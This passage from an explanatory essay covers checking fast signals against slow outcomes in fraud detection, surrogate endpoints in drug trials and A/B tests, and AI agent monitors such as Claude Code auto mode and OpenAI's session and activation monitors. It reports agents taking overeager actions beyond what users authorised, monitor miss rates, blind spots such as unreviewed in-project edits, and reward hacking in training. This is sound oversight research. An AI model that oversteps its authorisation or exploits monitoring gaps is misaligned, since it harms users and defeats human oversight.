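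Deng's remedy is to audit a random sample of automated decisions and state the assumption about drift. Suppose a bank will approve payments automatically only if at most 1% are fraudulent, and assumes that this share rises by at most 0.01 percentage points a day. If its audit labels are 40 days old on average, the share may have risen by 0.4 points since then, so the audits have to show that it was below 0.6%. In a single test at 95% confidence, that takes about 500 audited payments without a fraud, compared with about 300 if the labels were fresh. Once the labels are 100 days old, the share may have risen by a full point, so no number of audits is enough.

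The audits also use the investigators' time immediately, while their labels come later. Deng simulated this on three sets of financial data, without accounting for drift. The method automated 67% to 84% of decisions, but reviews and audits still covered 24% to 46% of cases. Too few audits delayed the start of automation, and too many eventually increased the total workload.

### Predicting a model's decline

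Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, tried to detect a fraud model's decline earlier by training a second model to predict its mistakes. They used two datasets from Mastercard, where labels can take one to six months to arrive. They trained the fraud model on two months of data and the second model on the fraud model's errors in the third month, then followed both for six more months.

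The second model raised the alarm in the fourth of those months on both datasets. The other methods, which looked for changes in the inputs or in the fraud model's confidence, did so in the fifth or sixth. It estimated the growth in false alarms fairly well:

| Change from first to sixth month | Estimated | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, payment data | +170% | +201% |
| False alarms, account data | +144% | +173% |
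| Share of fraud value caught, payment data | −34% | −56% |
| Share of fraud value caught, account data | −51% | −32% |

The estimates of fraud caught had the right direction but were far off in size, too optimistic on one dataset and too pessimistic on the other. Their formula also divides by the total value of actual fraud, which a bank cannot know until the labels arrive. The false-alarm estimates are therefore stronger evidence that the method would work in practice.

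This does not contradict Deng's proof, because the second model relies on future mistakes resembling those of the third month. A new kind of fraud that resembles ordinary transactions would still get past both models. The experiment also began monitoring immediately after the third month. A bank whose labels take up to six months to arrive would have to train the second model on older mistakes, which might shorten its lead. The selective-labels problem also remains, because the card issuer had declined about half of the transactions in the payment data.

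Even after an early alarm, the bank still has to replace its model. *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts* describes how strict quality checks on each new model create a second delay at financial firms, between detecting drift and putting the new model into use. As a quicker response when monitors disagree, Solozobov suggests speeding up the label checks on a sample of recent decisions.

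## Randomised trials that use early measures for late outcomes

Backtests and fraud records show how well an early measure predicts a late outcome when nobody tampers with the measure, but not what happens when somebody changes it. For example, tweets about flu rise and fall with flu cases, but stopping people from tweeting would not reduce the number of cases.

A randomised trial can show this, because chance decides who gets the treatment and the two groups differ systematically in nothing else.

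### When a surrogate can replace the outcome

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for relying on a surrogate. Among patients with the same surrogate value, those who got the treatment and those who didn't must have the same chance of each outcome. With A for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome:

P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) uses a version that also holds constant what researchers knew about each patient before treatment, such as age.

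A surrogate can predict the outcome well and still fail this condition. In an invented trial, 1,000 heart-attack patients take a drug that suppresses irregular heartbeats, and another 1,000 take a placebo:

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo, frequent irregular beats | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Placebo, few irregular beats | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Drug, frequent irregular beats | 100 | 16 | 16% |
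| Drug, few irregular beats | 900 | 72 | 8% |

Patients with frequent irregular beats die more often in both groups, and the drug cuts the number of these patients from 500 to 100. Applying the placebo group's death rates to the drug group gives a forecast of 28 deaths, compared with 60 in the placebo group. But 88 patients die, because the drug also adds 6 percentage points to everyone's risk of death in a way that the heartbeat count doesn't reflect. Statisticians call it the *surrogate paradox* when the surrogate improves but the outcome gets worse.

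A useless drug can fail the condition too. Suppose that damage to the heart causes both the irregular beats and the deaths, and the drug suppresses only the beats, in 400 of the 500 patients who have them. Sixty patients die with or without the drug. But the 900 drug patients with few irregular beats include 400 with damaged hearts, so 5.6% of the 900 die instead of 2%, and the forecast of 28 deaths is still wrong. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) states both requirements: the treatment's whole effect has to pass through the early measure, and no hidden factor may influence both that measure and the outcome.

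Nobody can test the condition without the late outcomes, which are exactly what a new trial lacks.

### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat and killed patients

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden death. One of its drugs, flecainide, had been sold in the United States since 1985 to treat a more serious rhythm disorder.

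*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes a trial of 1,498 patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Of these, 755 took flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and 743 took a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months. Patients on the drugs were 3.6 times as likely to die of a rhythm disturbance (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9) and 2.5 times as likely to die of any cause (1.6 to 4.5).

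The drugs suppressed the extra beats. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that rhythm disturbances and episodes of poor blood supply to the heart were about as common in both groups, but were more often fatal in patients taking the drugs. A follow-up trial of another drug, ethmozine, also ended early because of excess deaths.

A doctor who judged these drugs by the heart monitor would have seen patients improving. When one of them died, the doctor could easily have blamed the heart attack, since some patients die after a heart attack even without the drugs. Doctors could detect the harm only by comparing treated patients with untreated ones.

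However, a trial's findings of harm can be over-generalised as easily as promising surrogate results. CAST covered only one kind of patient, but *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since avoided the drug in many other heart conditions without direct evidence that it is harmful there.

### Selling a drug before the proof is complete

If a drug works, waiting for a survival trial also leads to deaths it could have prevented. In 1992, during the AIDS crisis, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced *accelerated approval* to shorten this wait. A company may sell a drug for a serious condition once it has shown an effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", in the words of the FDA's *Project Confirm*. For cancer drugs, the surrogate is usually the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The company must still run a confirmatory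 trial. If that trial shows a benefit, the FDA grants regular approval. Otherwise, the company or the FDA can withdraw the drug.

In this hybrid design, action comes before checking. Withdrawing a drug that doesn't work protects future patients, but earlier patients have already lost months on it.

#### How often the confirmation came

*Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (Ronnebaum) counted approvals across diseases up to December 2025, excluding vaccines, blood products, and gene and cell therapies. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) followed 167 cancer approvals until August 2024. *Only 43% of fast-tracked cancer drugs show benefits* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports a study of 46 cancer approvals, all more than five years old. Each approval covers one use of a drug, so a single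 drug can have several approvals.

| Approvals counted | Regular approval | Still pending | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most drug types, 1992–2025 (Ronnebaum) | 60% | 26% | 14% |
| Cancer, 1992–2022 (Tibau and colleagues) | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Cancer, over five years old (Becker's Hospital Review) | 63% | 15% | 22% |

A drug can win regular approval without a trial showing that it helps patients live longer or better. In the group of 46, 63% won regular approval, but only 43% had shown such a benefit in a confirmatory trial. This happens because the confirmatory trial, which is the slow check, often relies on a surrogate too. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, cite research that found this reliance in more than half of accelerated approvals.

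Many approvals are pending only because they are new, but some are overdue. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 American cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation had passed their deadlines. The time to confirmation also varies widely. According to the FDA's *Verified Clinical Benefit* list, Imbruvica, a leukaemia drug, went from accelerated to regular approval in under six months, while Clolar, for children with leukaemia, took more than 17 years.

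Good results also tend to arrive sooner. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, confirmatory trials that showed a high benefit took a median of 2.3 years, compared with 3.9 years for the others. A success rate calculated only from finished trials is therefore likely to overstate how well the drugs still awaiting results will do.

#### How early permission slows the check

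Once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. The FDA says companies therefore often run the confirmatory trial on patients at an earlier stage of treatment. Companies also have little financial reason to hurry a trial that could end the drug's sales.

Starting the trial before approval avoids some of this. Among the 31 cancer approvals that ended in withdrawal, Tibau and colleagues found a median wait of 3.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already under way at approval and 7.3 years when it wasn't. That comparison is small, and the two sets of drugs may have differed in other ways. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) describes how Congress changed the law in 2022, after a dispute over the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. The FDA can now require that the trial be under way at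 approval, companies have to report progress every 180 days, and withdrawal is quicker.

Accelerated approval at least requires a confirmatory trial. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports a concern that the FDA immediately grants some cancer drugs regular approval based on a surrogate endpoint, which removes that requirement.

#### The case for early access

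The FDA estimates that accelerated approval brought cancer drugs to patients a median of 3.1 years sooner. A patient with a year to live would die before a drug delayed by three years arrived. Kaltenboeck and colleagues credit accelerated approval with early access to antiretroviral drugs for HIV and to imatinib, a major advance against one form of leukaemia. They also cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each.

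The distribution behind that average is very uneven. Naci and colleagues modelled 90 cancer approvals from 2012 to 2020 and the roughly 179,000 people on Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, who got the drugs early. They estimated a gain of 76,164 years of life, but three approvals accounted for 68% of it. Only 45% of the patients took a drug shown to lengthen survival for their condition, and 17% took one that later lost its approval for that use. The extra cost was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained.

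A success rate alone cannot settle the dispute between critics and defenders. As in the cost model, a few very good drugs can justify many failures if the failures do little harm. But the drugs that failed in CAST increased deaths, and harm that severe can outweigh the benefits of the successful drugs.

### Forecasting a late effect from several early ones

One early measure rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues proposed combining several into a *surrogate index*, a forecast of the late outcome for each person. Researchers first take older records that contain both early measures and late outcomes, and fit a model of the average outcome for people with given early measures S and background X:

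μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

They then apply the model to everyone in a new trial. The estimated late effect is the average forecast in the treated group minus the average forecast in the control group.

Suppose that, in past records, 80% of people with a job after one year also had one after ten, compared with 40% of the rest. If a training course raises employment after one year from 50% to 60%, the index forecasts that employment after ten years will rise from 60% to 64%. The forecast is too high if the course pushes people into jobs that don't last.

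The method requires that Prentice's condition hold for all the early measures together and that the link between early and late outcomes be the same in the old records as in the trial. Adding measures makes it more plausible that they capture the treatment's whole effect, but it may not remove hidden causes. For example, motivated people may both find work quickly and keep it, whatever the course does.

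Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training experiment in California. They could estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years using employment figures from only the first year and a half, and the standard errors were 35% smaller than with the long-run data. The index is more precise because it leaves out variation in later employment that the early measures can't predict. Like the insurer's margin of error, though, these standard errors account only for sampling error.

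*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar success with customer revenue. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months.

### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked the method on a much larger set of experiments: 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 test arms (versions compared with the existing service). They used each user's first 14 days to forecast the same measure averaged over 63 days. They then checked whether Netflix would have made the same launch decisions using the forecasts as using the 63-day results, if it launched every version whose estimated effect was positive and statistically significant.

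The decisions agreed about 95% of the time. The abstract then gives "79% and 65% recall", as if both figures were shares of the winning versions that the index found. The body of the paper makes clear that they measure different things:

- *Precision* was 79%. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched on the 14-day forecast, 79% also won at 63 days.
- *Recall* was 65%. Of the versions that won at 63 days, the forecast would have identified 65%, so Netflix would have missed about a third.

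High agreement and modest recall are compatible because most versions don't win. Suppose 100 of 1,000 versions win at 63 days:

| | Launch at 14 days | Don't launch at 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Wins at 63 days | 65 | 35 |
| Doesn't win at 63 days | 17 | 883 |

The decisions agree in 948 cases (95%), mostly because both tests reject the same 883 versions. A company that never launched anything would match the 63-day results 90% of the time but find no winners.

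The 95% must refer to launch decisions. Zhang and colleagues also describe it as agreement between statistical conclusions, which would count "harmful" and "no clear effect" as different conclusions. But about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, compared with 86.5% of the forecasts, so at least 7.5% of those conclusions must have differed, more than the 5% that 95% agreement would allow.

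Two-week tests may still be worthwhile even though they miss a third of the winners. Netflix would need to run about 53% more tests to find as many winners, and the shorter tests could in principle allow up to 300% more. This assumes that the extra tests cost little and that the extra ideas are as good as the existing ones.

None of the versions that would have launched based on the forecast was significantly harmful at 63 days. If there were about 90 such versions, as the example implies, the true rate of harmful launches could still be around 3%. The test was also fairly easy because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days, and two months may be too short for some harms to appear.

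### What technology companies have learned

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts largely agreed that an effect rarely switches between good and bad over time. But there is little systematic public evidence for this, because few companies run long experiments.

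The known reversals often involve the quality of content. Facebook weakened its protections against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had passed that of the comparison group. The experts also named pricing changes as examples, along with games that push players to spend more, after which the players leave.

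For everyday decisions, they found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, the early value of the same measure the company cares about later. They distrusted elaborate indices that nobody could explain to decision-makers. They also preferred to learn the link between early and late effects from past experiments, as Chou's blending rule does, rather than from ordinary user records, which can mislead. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, estimates from such records were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

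Even a link learned from experiments can break once people start to exploit it. One participant's example was a company that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity rises, but it no longer means that users like the product. (AI models trained to raise a proxy can cause the same problem.)

The experts' main advice was to keep running at least a few long experiments, since nothing else can validate a surrogate. Companies tend to stop a test early if the first results look very bad, which protects users but leaves few long-run records of harmful changes. So companies know less about how well their early measures predict lasting harm than lasting benefit.

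## AI monitors in controlled tests and in production

An AI agent that edits files and runs commands can take hundreds of actions in an afternoon. Synchronous monitoring makes the agent wait while each action is reviewed. After-the-fact monitoring lets it work at full speed, but some harm will occur before the review, possibly from an irreversible action that takes only a second.

Claude Code's auto mode reviews actions before they run, and Anthropic has published both its design and its error rates. OpenAI has published less about the system that reviews its coding agents' work afterwards. The miss rate in ordinary use is the hardest number to obtain for both systems, because nobody labels a miss unless they notice the damage.

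### Which actions get a review

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run immediately. So do narrow commands that the user has approved in advance.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can inspect and undo them with version control (software that keeps earlier versions of files).
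- A classifier model reviews everything else before it runs, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project.

The exemption for edits assumes that the user can undo them completely. But version control restores only the file, not anything another program has done because of the edit.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests about running and maintaining servers. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 93 of them (36.8%) were edits inside the project, which the classifier never reviewed. This gap in review was widest in cleanup tasks, where the agent often edited files because the usual command was unavailable. In those tasks, auto mode missed 92.9% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

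According to Anthropic's documentation, the current version of Claude Code sends edits to certain protected files to the classifier. Before running a command that could discard work not yet recorded in version control, Claude Code also checks for such work and passes the result to the classifier. The result indicates whether the user could undo the damage.

OpenAI runs its coding agent Codex in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment where it can edit only certain folders and has no network access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate model that reviews an action only if it has to leave the sandbox. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found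 a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

These exemptions save a lot of time. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that an AI model took a median of 3.2 seconds to approve a command. At that speed, reviewing all 10,000 actions would take nearly nine hours, and reviewing 720 would take 38 minutes. But the monitor will miss any harm done inside the exempt area, however accurate it is.

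### A quick filter, then a slower second look

When an action reaches auto mode's classifier, the model first answers "block" or "allow" in one word, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is "allow", the action runs. If it is "block", the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the second answer is final. The second review can reduce false alarms by allowing harmless actions that were blocked at first. It cannot catch harmful actions that the first answer allowed, and it can increase misses by overturning a correct block.

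Anthropic's results from March 2026 show both effects:

| Test | Quick filter alone | Filter, then reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate on 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Miss rate on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An *overeager* action is an agent's attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

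Suppose 10,000 actions reach the classifier and one in 1,000 is harmful. The base rate is invented, and the error rates are those for ordinary and overeager actions:

| | Quick filter alone | Filter, then reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions blocked | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Harmful actions let through | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 849 | 40 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1% | 17% |

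The reasoning step runs on about 860 actions. Compared with the filter alone, it prevents about 810 wrongful blocks but lets through one more harmful action. The filter alone would be better only if missing a harmful action were worse than about 780 wrongful blocks.

A single wrongful block does little harm in auto mode, because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. But after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and asks the user, which is the kind of interruption it was supposed to remove. At the 8.5% false-alarm rate without the reasoning step, a long session would reach 20 wrongful blocks after about 235 reviewed actions, compared with about 5,000 at the 0.4% rate with it.

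The trade-off between misses and wrongful blocks also depends on the base rate of harmful actions, which nobody knows. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, accepting one more miss avoids about 78,000 wrongful blocks instead of 780.

#### How far to trust the 17%

The 17% rate comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed, so the true rate for actions like these could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that was worth its side effects.

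Ji and colleagues' requests concentrate on this weakness, since they make the user's aim clear but not the permitted scope. Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). Among the actions that the classifier reviewed, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 32% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used such different work. An overseer using the cost model therefore needs a miss rate measured on their own kind of requests.

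In a later two-week pilot, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. These attacks are more malicious than what Claude does unprompted, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17% for overeager actions.

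Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all permission checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reads every request carefully.

### Trying the command in a sandbox first

Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic leaves these out so that neither the agent nor text on a hostile web page can persuade the classifier to approve an action. In its tests, including them made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Without them, though, the classifier has to predict what a command will do largely from the command's text.

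Wu and colleagues built a system, Caper, that runs an agent's command before judging it. It takes a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, runs the command there with the network disconnected, and gives a model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise the system restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

They tested it on 102 tasks in which a project's own tool destroyed a file that the user wanted to keep. Each task had a harmless twin, with the same request and the same command but a safe tool. A monitor that receives only the request and the command can't tell the twins apart, for the same reason that Deng's bank couldn't distinguish its two possible worlds. The same approving model did much better when it knew what had happened:

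| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The prediction came from the same model, which could also read the files that the command used. The prediction prevented at least as much harm as the observation did, but only by blocking most of the harmless twins too. Observing the command in the sandbox added only about half a second to an approved command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. Most of the total delay came from the approving model, which took about as long without the report.

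On a broader set of 682 tasks, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode's design and 10.0% when Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with a cheaper agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the result is evidence about the design, not the accuracy of the classifier Anthropic deploys.

The timing of the check also mattered. Another system, YoloFS, lets each command take effect and then shows the agent a summary of the changes so that it can undo any mistakes. Of the 102 dangerous tasks, 35.3% ended in harm with YoloFS, compared with 7.8% with Caper. The agent undid something in 66 of the YoloFS runs. Of the 36 runs in which it undid nothing, 33 ended in harm.

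Caper produces the result of a slow check in seconds, but only for effects that appear inside the sandbox. It can't test sending an email or making a payment there, and a program may behave differently the next time it runs. The tests also did not include an adversary who had adapted to the system.

### Reviewing whole sessions afterwards

A monitor that reads a finished session has more information than one that must judge a single action. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system of the first kind, which OpenAI disclosed in March 2026. The model GPT-5.4 Thinking reads everything the user and the agent wrote, the agent's private reasoning, its actions and their results. It completes the review within 30 minutes of the session's end and sends suspicious cases to people.

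In five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them because OpenAI staff were testing the monitor. That is at most about one session in 10,000, or about seven alerts a day, few enough for people to investigate each one. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

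The 30 minutes start when the session ends, so the delay before an action is reviewed depends on how long the agent keeps working. In an eight-hour session, a harmful action in the first minute could go unreviewed for eight and a half hours. As agents take on longer tasks, the delay between early actions and an end-of-session review grows, even if the monitor gets faster.

Reviewing actions one at a time, by contrast, can miss their combined effect. After problems with a new long-running model in internal use, OpenAI concluded in July 2026 that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. It paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the monitoring to follow whole sequences of actions, as a session review does, but with the ability to pause a session while it is still running.

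Figures for monitoring coverage depend on which activity a company counts. In March, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover less than 0.1% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that its earlier monitoring did not cover all training runs and other internal uses in which models had tools. The March figure therefore understates the share of all OpenAI's agent activity that went unmonitored.

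### Detectors that run while a model is working

A developer can reduce the latency further with detectors that run while the model is still producing its answer. Some detectors read the text, while others, called *probes* or activation classifiers, use the model's *activations*. These are the internal numbers the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small model trained to recognise patterns in these numbers that accompany some kind of behaviour. It can run on every token because the larger model computes the activations anyway.

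Since August 2026, OpenAI has required a system of this kind for all training and evaluation runs in which its more capable models use tools. Activation classifiers check every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's actions, its reasoning and the whole sequence of events. As in auto mode, only a small part of the activity gets this second, more intensive check.

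OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though this varies a lot between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company didn't say what share of its total computing is monitored, so the overall increase in its computing is unknown. OpenAI's post also gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for the classifiers. A probe that checks every token has many chances to raise a false alarm in a long session, so the later stages have to clear nearly all of the false alarms.

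Detection is immediate, but the response takes longer. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring flags something concerning. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages three teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The pause could therefore come an hour after the monitoring first flags the problem.

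This rule makes stopping the default when the slow check is late. Auto mode has a similar rule for a much shorter wait. When Anthropic's server reviews an action but returns no verdict, for example because the check timed out, Claude Code denies the action. Without such rules, an overloaded or broken monitor would let every action through.

Anthropic also uses detectors to look for planted instructions in the web pages, files and command output that the agent reads. If a detector flags something, it adds a warning before the agent receives the material. A false alarm does much less harm than a wrongful refusal, since the agent can still use the material. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it expected only a small effect on cost and delay. In newer versions, the server can review an action as part of the request that produces it, so a separate call to the classifier isn't needed.

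The published test of these defences shows little about what the detectors add, because the models resisted almost every attack without them. The company Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. With auto mode off, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if that figure covers the same three models.

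### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model then graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting records from a live company database.

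Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The gap held at every level of severity. That is encouraging, but the percentages cover only flagged sessions, so auto mode could still be worse overall. For example, if Anthropic's systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto-mode sessions, the manual sessions would include 63 with serious harm and the auto-mode sessions would include 72.

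A difference like that could arise if the safety systems flag sessions in which the agent only attempts something dangerous. When auto mode blocks the attempt, the session counts as flagged but harmless. This lowers the percentage of flagged sessions that are harmful, but doesn't show how often harm still occurs.

The users also chose their own mode. People who work on live databases may prefer manual approval because their work is dangerous, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. On the other hand, auto-mode sessions may run longer and give the agent more opportunities to do harm, which would make auto mode look worse. Unlike Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the comparison can't separate the effect of the mode from differences between the users and their work. A better comparison would switch a random half of accounts to auto mode and count harm in a random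 sample of all sessions, flagged or not.

Counts of blocked actions are even harder to interpret. The payroll company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included a denial, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is effective. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block even if the agent does nothing wrong.

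### Misses that nobody reports

A cardholder who misses a fraudulent payment today may still find it on next month's statement, but a developer whose agent has copied a password to the wrong place may never find out, in which case the label never arrives. The slow checks on AI monitors come mostly from people who happen to notice something, reviewers who examine what the monitor flagged, and other AI models that grade the sessions. A grader that makes the same mistakes as the monitor will mark the monitor's misses as harmless.

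Anthropic's sample of 52 overeager actions includes only those that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out harmful actions that everybody overlooked. If those are also harder for the classifier to detect, its real miss rate is higher than 17%.

OpenAI reported in March that its monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately, as well as some they hadn't reported. It also acknowledged that it can't yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on open-ended real traffic. Even if employees' reports were a random sample of all the harmful sessions, a monitor that caught 30 out of 30 could still have a miss rate of nearly 10%.

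The harmful sessions that employees report are unlikely to be a random sample of all harmful sessions. Suppose there are 100 obvious harmful sessions and 100 subtle ones, and the monitor catches 90 of the obvious ones and 10 of the subtle ones. Employees report 20 sessions, all obvious, and the monitor has flagged 18 of them. The miss rate estimated from the reports is 10%, but the true rate is 50%. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and catching a second batch, because the fish that are easy to catch turn up both times.

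#### Checking what the monitor passed

The most direct way to count misses is to label a random sample of the cases the monitor did not flag. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used this method on a classifier with a different job. The classifier looked for security rules in developers' instructions to Claude Code and decided which of them a built-in control could enforce. Two people labelled 60 items from each of its three categories without knowing its answers, and the researchers weighted the labels by the size of each category. They estimated that the classifier had found 67% of the security rules, with an interval from 52% to 87%. The interval is wide partly because each label in the largest category counted about 26 times as much as one in the smallest.

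This method needs far more labels when harm is rare. If 100 harmful sessions are hidden among 10 million unflagged ones, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one unflagged session in 100,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 of them and find no harm. Sampling more heavily where the monitor's score is high, as Manapat suggested for card payments, reduces the work if misses tend to have higher scores than harmless sessions. Heavier sampling helps much less with misses that the monitor scored as entirely safe.

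Developers therefore also rely on planted cases. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions, and their reviewer denied 90.3% of the overeager actions in them. OpenAI has also replayed real incidents. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that its rebuilt monitoring caught considerably more of the misaligned actions in a small set of past cases, and that those it still missed were all of low severity. But someone had to notice those incidents before OpenAI could replay them, and planted cases contain only the kinds of harm that their designers thought of.

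Even a reviewer with unlimited time may mislabel an overeager action, because the correct label depends on what the user meant. The user's approval at the time is weak evidence of that. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions users had approved. If users approve most requests out of habit, some of the remaining 0.9% were correct refusals, and some of the 99.1% were mistakes that both the user and the reviewer made. A developer could get better labels by taking a small random sample of completed actions, flagged or not, and asking users soon afterwards whether they had wanted each result.

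## Training a model against the fast signal

A company that deploys a monitor can measure its miss rate and expect the figure to hold for a while, because the agent's habits stay much the same. Training changes those habits, so the company can no longer expect the figure to hold. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a scorer gives each attempt a number called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scorer gives high marks to some kind of bad answer, training makes the model produce more of those answers, and the scorer's errors become more common.

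Training also needs far more judgments than careful people can supply. If a run includes a million attempts and a proper review of each takes an hour, the reviews would occupy 500 people for a year. The developer instead uses a quick scorer, usually another model. Sending a few attempts to careful reviewers helps only if their answers come back in time. If a review takes a week, training may have changed the model's behaviour before the result arrives.

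### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

Evans's *Predicting Slow Judgment* is an early statement of this problem. Ideally, an AI system would choose the action that a person would approve of most after, say, five days of thought. Those judgments cost too much to collect in bulk, whereas snap judgments and data on advertising revenue are easy to collect. Evans wrote that optimising for these easier signals might work well at first but "will ultimately diverge" from what people would want on reflection. Evans proposed using them to predict the slow judgment instead, and optimising for that prediction.

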